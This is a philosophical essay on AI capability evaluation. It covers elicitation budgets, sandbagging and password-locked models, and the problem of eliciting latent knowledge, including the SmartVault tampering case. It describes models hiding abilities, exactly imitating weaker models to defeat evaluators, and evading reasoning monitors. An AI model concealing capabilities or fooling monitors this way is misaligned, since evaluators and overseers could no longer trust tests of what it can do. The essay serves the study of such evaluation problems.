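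Harding and Sharadin think that refusal training usually leaves a model's abilities intact and makes the model less likely to try. They then imagine refusal training that works perfectly, so that no prompt ever gets the model to attempt a harmful task. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One repair is to require that the model have a practically available action that would lead to success. For language models, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the probability of the relevant outputs. But probability comes in degrees, so a definition that began without a budget now needs a cut-off too, and someone must decide whether an output that appears once in a billion attempts is available.

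### Three ways to read a budget

A chemist who finds no lead in a water sample also reports the smallest amount the test could have detected. Whether the lead is there doesn't depend on how sensitive the test is. An elicitation budget could likewise be the detection limit of a test for something that is really in the model.

The best evidence for this reading comes from experiments by Tice and colleagues, which Mahran (2026) describes in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. The researchers added random noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform, and scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Noise also raised the scores of two password-locked models when the password was missing, but had no appreciable effect when the password was present and the models were already performing at full ability. Since random noise contains no mathematics or science, whatever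 produced the better answers must already have been in the weights.

Very different methods also tend to recover similar amounts of hidden ability from password-locked models. Le and colleagues reset a model's internal activity without training it, and recovered about as much ability as fine-tuning did. If the methods had been creating the ability, it would be a strange coincidence for them to reach the same score the model gets when given the password.

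However, all these models had a finished but hidden skill. A model with an unfinished skill may not contain a definite amount of ability in the way that a water sample contains a definite amount of lead. Tice and colleagues also warned that noise might have a weaker effect on harder benchmarks, because noise damages the skill as well as whatever was suppressing it.

The budget might instead be a convention chosen for a purpose, like the rating of a safe. Testers rate some safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with a given set of tools, and the buyer uses the rating to judge whether the guards will arrive in time. A thirty-minute rating doesn't mean that nobody can open the safe, and it would be odd to ask whether the safe is "really" openable. An evaluator who sets the budget to match a thief's resources is doing much the same as the safe testers.

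This reading has a large practical advantage because it gives testers a reason to stop. Critics can dispute the number with facts about thieves, such as how much computing they can buy. Testers also don't have to decide whether training revealed an ability or taught it.

But the convention changes the question. Harding and Sharadin separate claims about what a model can do from claims about what a person can do by using it, and a thief's budget fits the second kind. If thieves get richer, the verdict changes even though the model's weights stay the same. That is acceptable on this reading, since the danger depends on both the thief and the model. But an evaluator worried about what the model might do unasked still has no answer, because no outsider's resources could set the limit.

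A more radical reading is that the model has a score at each budget, and there is no further fact about whether it has the ability. Someone who knew the score for every method at every budget could predict the result of any attempt to use the model. Asking whether it "really" had the ability would be like asking whether a man who is 178 centimeters tall is really tall. People agree about a model that needs 10 demonstrations and about one that needs 10 million. On this reading, they hesitate over one that needs 1,000 only because they are unsure how to apply the word "ability", even though they know the facts.

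Two models can have the same curve for different reasons. Suppose a task requires a ten-digit access code. One model has the code stored in its weights but is password-locked, and the other doesn't have the code at all. Both score 0% when prompted and 90% after training on one demonstration that contains the code. But even before that training, the locked model might do the task if the password appeared in its input, while the other could not.

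A curve limited to the points testers can measure leaves out a fact about these two models that matters for safety. Adding the score with the password as another point would capture it, but the curve would then have to include every input the model might ever receive, and nobody will ever have such a curve.

So an evaluator who is worried only about theft of the model can treat the budget as a convention. An evaluator who is worried about the model acting by itself needs there to be a fact about whether the weights contain the ability, and there is good evidence of such facts only for finished skills. For a half-formed ability, evaluators may be able to truthfully report only the scores at several budgets.

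### Whether more effort can hide an ability

Effort budgets make sense only if extra effort doesn't make abilities disappear. The formula in the first section makes this true by definition. In practice, testers usually replace one version of a system with the next, and the new version may be worse at some things.

Mahran describes an agent by which inputs it can tell apart. For example, a judge who reads only the final answer to a maths problem can't tell a sound solution from a flawed one that ends with the same number. Mahran explicitly assumes that a larger elicitation budget produces a system that can tell apart everything the earlier system could, and possibly more, but concedes that a different prompt can suppress a distinction as well as introduce one.

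For example, testers might add a step that summarizes a long program before the model looks for flaws in it. The summary helps the model keep track of the whole program, but it may omit the one line that contains the flaw. If it does, the model can't tell the faulty program from a correct one, although it could have without the summary.

Extra training has had the same effect in practice, as when training away refusals lowered most scores in the auditing game.

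The assumption is therefore false as a claim about any single system. An evaluator who tests only the final, most elaborate version may report that a model cannot do a task it did with an earlier version. Testers can make the assumption true of their results as a whole by keeping every version they build and crediting the model with its best result on each task. This takes more runs, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck, so testers should confirm the best results on new problems.

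Mahran's main result concerns a different way effort can fail. If a model can draw every distinction that a weaker model can, then in principle it can give exactly the weaker model's answers. As long as the imitation is exact, an evaluator who sees only the answers can't tell the two models apart, even with harder questions or better scaffolds. Passing a test therefore shows that a model can draw at least certain distinctions, but failing doesn't show that it can't, unless the evaluator assumes the model is cooperating.

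This result doesn't cover fine-tuning or noise because both change the weights and so, according to Mahran and to Harding and Sharadin, produce a different agent. These methods can break an exact imitation, but their success is only indirect evidence about the original model. An evaluator who avoids them to be sure of testing the original can't rule out an exact imitation, however much effort goes into prompts.

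The theorem shows that such an imitation is possible, but not that any model could find it or carry it out. To do so, a model would need information about how the weaker model behaves on every question the evaluator might ask. Mahran's proofs are also about telling inputs apart, which is necessary for doing a task but far from sufficient, because a system that only copies its input can tell all inputs apart.

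Real attempts at concealment have been far from perfect. In experiments by Li and colleagues that Mahran reviews, a monitor that read the models' reasoning and answers missed 2–6% of successful sandbagging attempts when the models didn't know about the monitor and 16–36% when they did. An evaluator can reasonably assume that a model can't imitate a weaker one exactly, but should state that assumption, because a failed test can't confirm it.

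### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers meet a similar problem when they ask what a model knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out the actions that lead to those videos.

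Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The video would look fine, but the predictor could hardly predict what a tampered camera would show without in some sense registering the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want a way to train the predictor to report what it knows.

An obvious method is to add a part, called the reporter, that answers questions. Developers could train it on simple situations in which people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. But this training could produce either a "direct translator", which puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

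The two reporters agree whenever people judge correctly, so they can do equally well in training. If the training data contains human mistakes, the human simulator does better because it copies them. Once the system tampers in a way that people can't detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Christiano and colleagues tried to favor the direct translator by penalizing reporters that were complicated or slow, but for each penalty they examined in detail, they could describe a case where it failed. For example, the predictor might represent the world as a huge number of tiny cells. Finding a diamond among them could take more computation than simulating a person looking at a screen, so a penalty on computing time would favor the human simulator.

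Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized part of this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They count an answer as honest if it is the most probable one according to the AI system's own picture of the world. They consider developers who reward answers that match an evaluator's best guess, using a method that would accept any system that does well in training. They prove that this method may produce a system that simulates the evaluator, even if the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that earns the highest reward in all circumstances will simulate the evaluator.

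For perfect training data, the theorem shows only that a dishonest reporter is possible, not how likely it is. It also doesn't apply to methods that select for honest systems in some other way, such as by examining their internals.

### What "knowing" leaves open

Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks and argue mainly from intuition, for example, that the predictor couldn't have foreseen the video without this knowledge. In an online discussion of their report, one of the team suggested a stricter use of the word, in which a model knows the value of something only if it behaves differently depending on that value in order to make better predictions. The same person added that this definition was not well-defined, and that this was the main way the whole problem was not well-defined.

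The team thought they could put off the question by working on cases in which the model obviously did know. That is a sensible way to look for a solution, but it doesn't help someone who wants to prove that no solution exists, because such proofs tend to rely on cases where it is unclear whether the model knows anything.

Friedl and colleagues avoid the question by giving the system an explicit picture of the world, made up of the same variables that people use, so every question put to the system refers to something in that picture. They note that an advanced system might divide up the world quite differently, and that it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something its picture doesn't contain. Their theorem therefore applies once someone has settled what the system believes.

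### The threshold problem

On one definition, a model knows a fact if someone could extract it from the model with less than a certain amount of effort. This definition is attractive because the researcher doesn't need a theory of belief, only a way to measure effort and a limit. The threshold problem is that there seems to be no good place to set the limit.

If the limit is too low, it excludes things that the model knows. The predictor that represents the world as tiny cells might use the diamond's position in every forecast, yet it might take a month of computing to turn those cells into the sentence "the diamond has gone". With a limit of a week, the predictor would count as not knowing where the diamond is.

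If the effort limit is too high, things that the extractor worked out will count as the model's latent knowledge. Suppose a file contains only the product of two large prime numbers. The product determines both primes, but if someone needs ten years of computing to find them, it would be strange to say that the file knew them. Similarly, a skilled analyst might discover the tampering from tiny flaws in the predicted video without using anything inside the predictor.

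In the extreme case, the extractor supplies all the information in the output. Someone who can choose a key as long as the message can decode a random string of letters into any message of that length. Christiano and colleagues warn of this danger in attempts to read a model's knowledge from its internal workings. When the translation is more complicated than the model itself, the reporter, which does the translating, can easily "make up" the structure that researchers hope to find.

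There may be no limit that avoids both errors. Suppose that the predictor uses one fact, which would take 1,000 hours to extract, and doesn't use another, which the extractor could work out from scratch in 10 hours:

| Limit on effort (invented) | The fact the predictor uses | The fact the extractor works out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | Wrongly excluded | Rightly excluded |
| 100 hours | Wrongly excluded | Wrongly admitted |
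| 2,000 hours | Rightly admitted | Wrongly admitted |

Every effort limit gives the wrong answer for at least one of them. This happens because of the order of the required amounts of effort, so choosing the limit more carefully can't fix it.

A limit that grows with the model can become too loose when the model is large. In the discussion of the 2021 report, the team member hoped that an honest reporter would not need to be more complicated than the predictor, apart from an allowance for the complexity of the human picture of the world. The reporter might even need only 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. But if researchers measured complexity in weights, 0.1% of a predictor with a trillion weights would be a billion weights. A language model of that size is small, but it could draw some conclusions of its own. The Codex definition's limit on fine-tuning data has the same weakness.

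Researchers could also run the extractor without the predictor. If an analyst needs 10 hours to detect the tampering whether or not they have access to the predictor, the predictor contributed nothing. If access cuts the time from 5,000 hours to 1,000, something inside the predictor helped. This comparison is better than a simple limit on effort because it separates the extractor's own work from the predictor's contribution. But a researcher would still have to decide how much help amounts to knowledge.

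### How closely the two problems match

Evaluators who look for latent abilities and researchers who look for latent knowledge both measure effort, choose a cut-off and risk creating what they later claim to find. But they differ greatly in how they can check their results and defend the cut-off.

| | Latent ability | Latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What people spend effort on | Prompts, tools, running time and fine-tuning | Training a reporter or decoding the model's internal activity |
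| If the limit is too low | They miss abilities that others will find | They deny that the model knows facts it uses |
| If the limit is too high | Training teaches the model the task | The extractor works out the answer |
| Can they check a success? | Often, by seeing whether the task got done | Often not, if the fact is hidden from them |
| What could justify the limit? | The means of a particular thief or user | Nothing comparable |

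When a fine-tuned model breaks into a test computer, evaluators can see that it succeeded, even if they disagree about whether the training taught it to do so. But when a reporter reports that the camera is working properly, they may be unable to tell whether it is a direct translator or a human simulator. More effort on extraction would only produce more answers with the same uncertainty.

This also rules out some of the tools for telling whether training revealed an ability or taught it. For example, calculating excess description length requires the right answer to every training question, and testers don't have the right answers for facts that people can't observe. They can use easier questions instead, but the two reporters give the same answers to those.

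The second difference is in how the required effort affects the risk. If thieves lack the resources to bring out a dangerous ability, they can't use it, so the effort required is part of what makes the model safe from them. If the vault's owner lacks the resources to find out that the camera is faulty, the diamond is still gone. The owner's resources limit what the owner can learn, not what the predictor knows. A limit based on those resources would be a reasonable budget for an investigation, but a poor way to define what the predictor knows.

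Neither difference matches the distinction between ability and knowledge exactly. The owner could send someone into the vault to look, and it might take decades to check whether a model is good at long-term planning. What people can check also changes over time. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846.

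When an evaluator asks what a model might do unasked, there is also no thief whose resources limit how much effort to consider, so the evaluator's problem is much like the vault owner's. The evaluator's main remaining advantage is that people can usually check whether a task got done, but this helps only if they can get the model to attempt it.

### Knowledge that a model uses but cannot report

In the 2021 discussion of the Codex definition, Barnes described a case for which no extraction budget may be enough. A model might use a fact in its plans even though no prompt or fine-tuning could get it to state that fact. The part of the model that works out the fact would be connected to the part that makes plans but not to the part that produces answers.

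Barnes compared this to people's subconscious knowledge, which can help them do things even though they can't put it into words or train themselves to. For instance, many people can catch a ball but can't say how they judge where it will land.

An evaluator who tried to get such a model to state the fact would fail at every budget. The scores would stay flat from the first prompt to the last training run, which would look like good evidence that the model didn't know the fact. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model can plan with the fact but cannot report it, and the evaluator has tested only the reporting. Nobody has to decide which of the two is the real ability. But someone who asks whether the model knows the fact usually wants to know whether it could act on it, and the flat scores are misleading about that.

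Barnes was concerned with whether a model could use a fact in a plan to outsmart people who didn't know it, which doesn't depend on how hard the fact is to extract. Barnes would also accept as close enough a model that knew the fact only in combination with something else, since a little thought or learning might lead it to the fact itself. Deciding how much thought or learning counts as "a little" raises the threshold problem again, although here the effort is the model's own.

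This suggests testing whether a model uses a fact, without asking it to report anything. Researchers could tamper with the camera in some runs but not others, keep everything people can see the same, and check whether the model's plans change. Under Mahran's assumptions, a model that responds differently to two situations must be able to distinguish them, so a change in plans would be evidence that the model can detect the tampering. Finding such a change might take only a few runs.

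The test is limited to kinds of tampering that researchers have thought of and can carry out, whereas the SmartVault worry is about kinds they would never think of. The system might also be reacting to something that accompanies the tampering, such as a brief drop in voltage, without registering that the camera is now unreliable. And if its plans don't change, it may still know about the tampering but have no reason to act on it yet.
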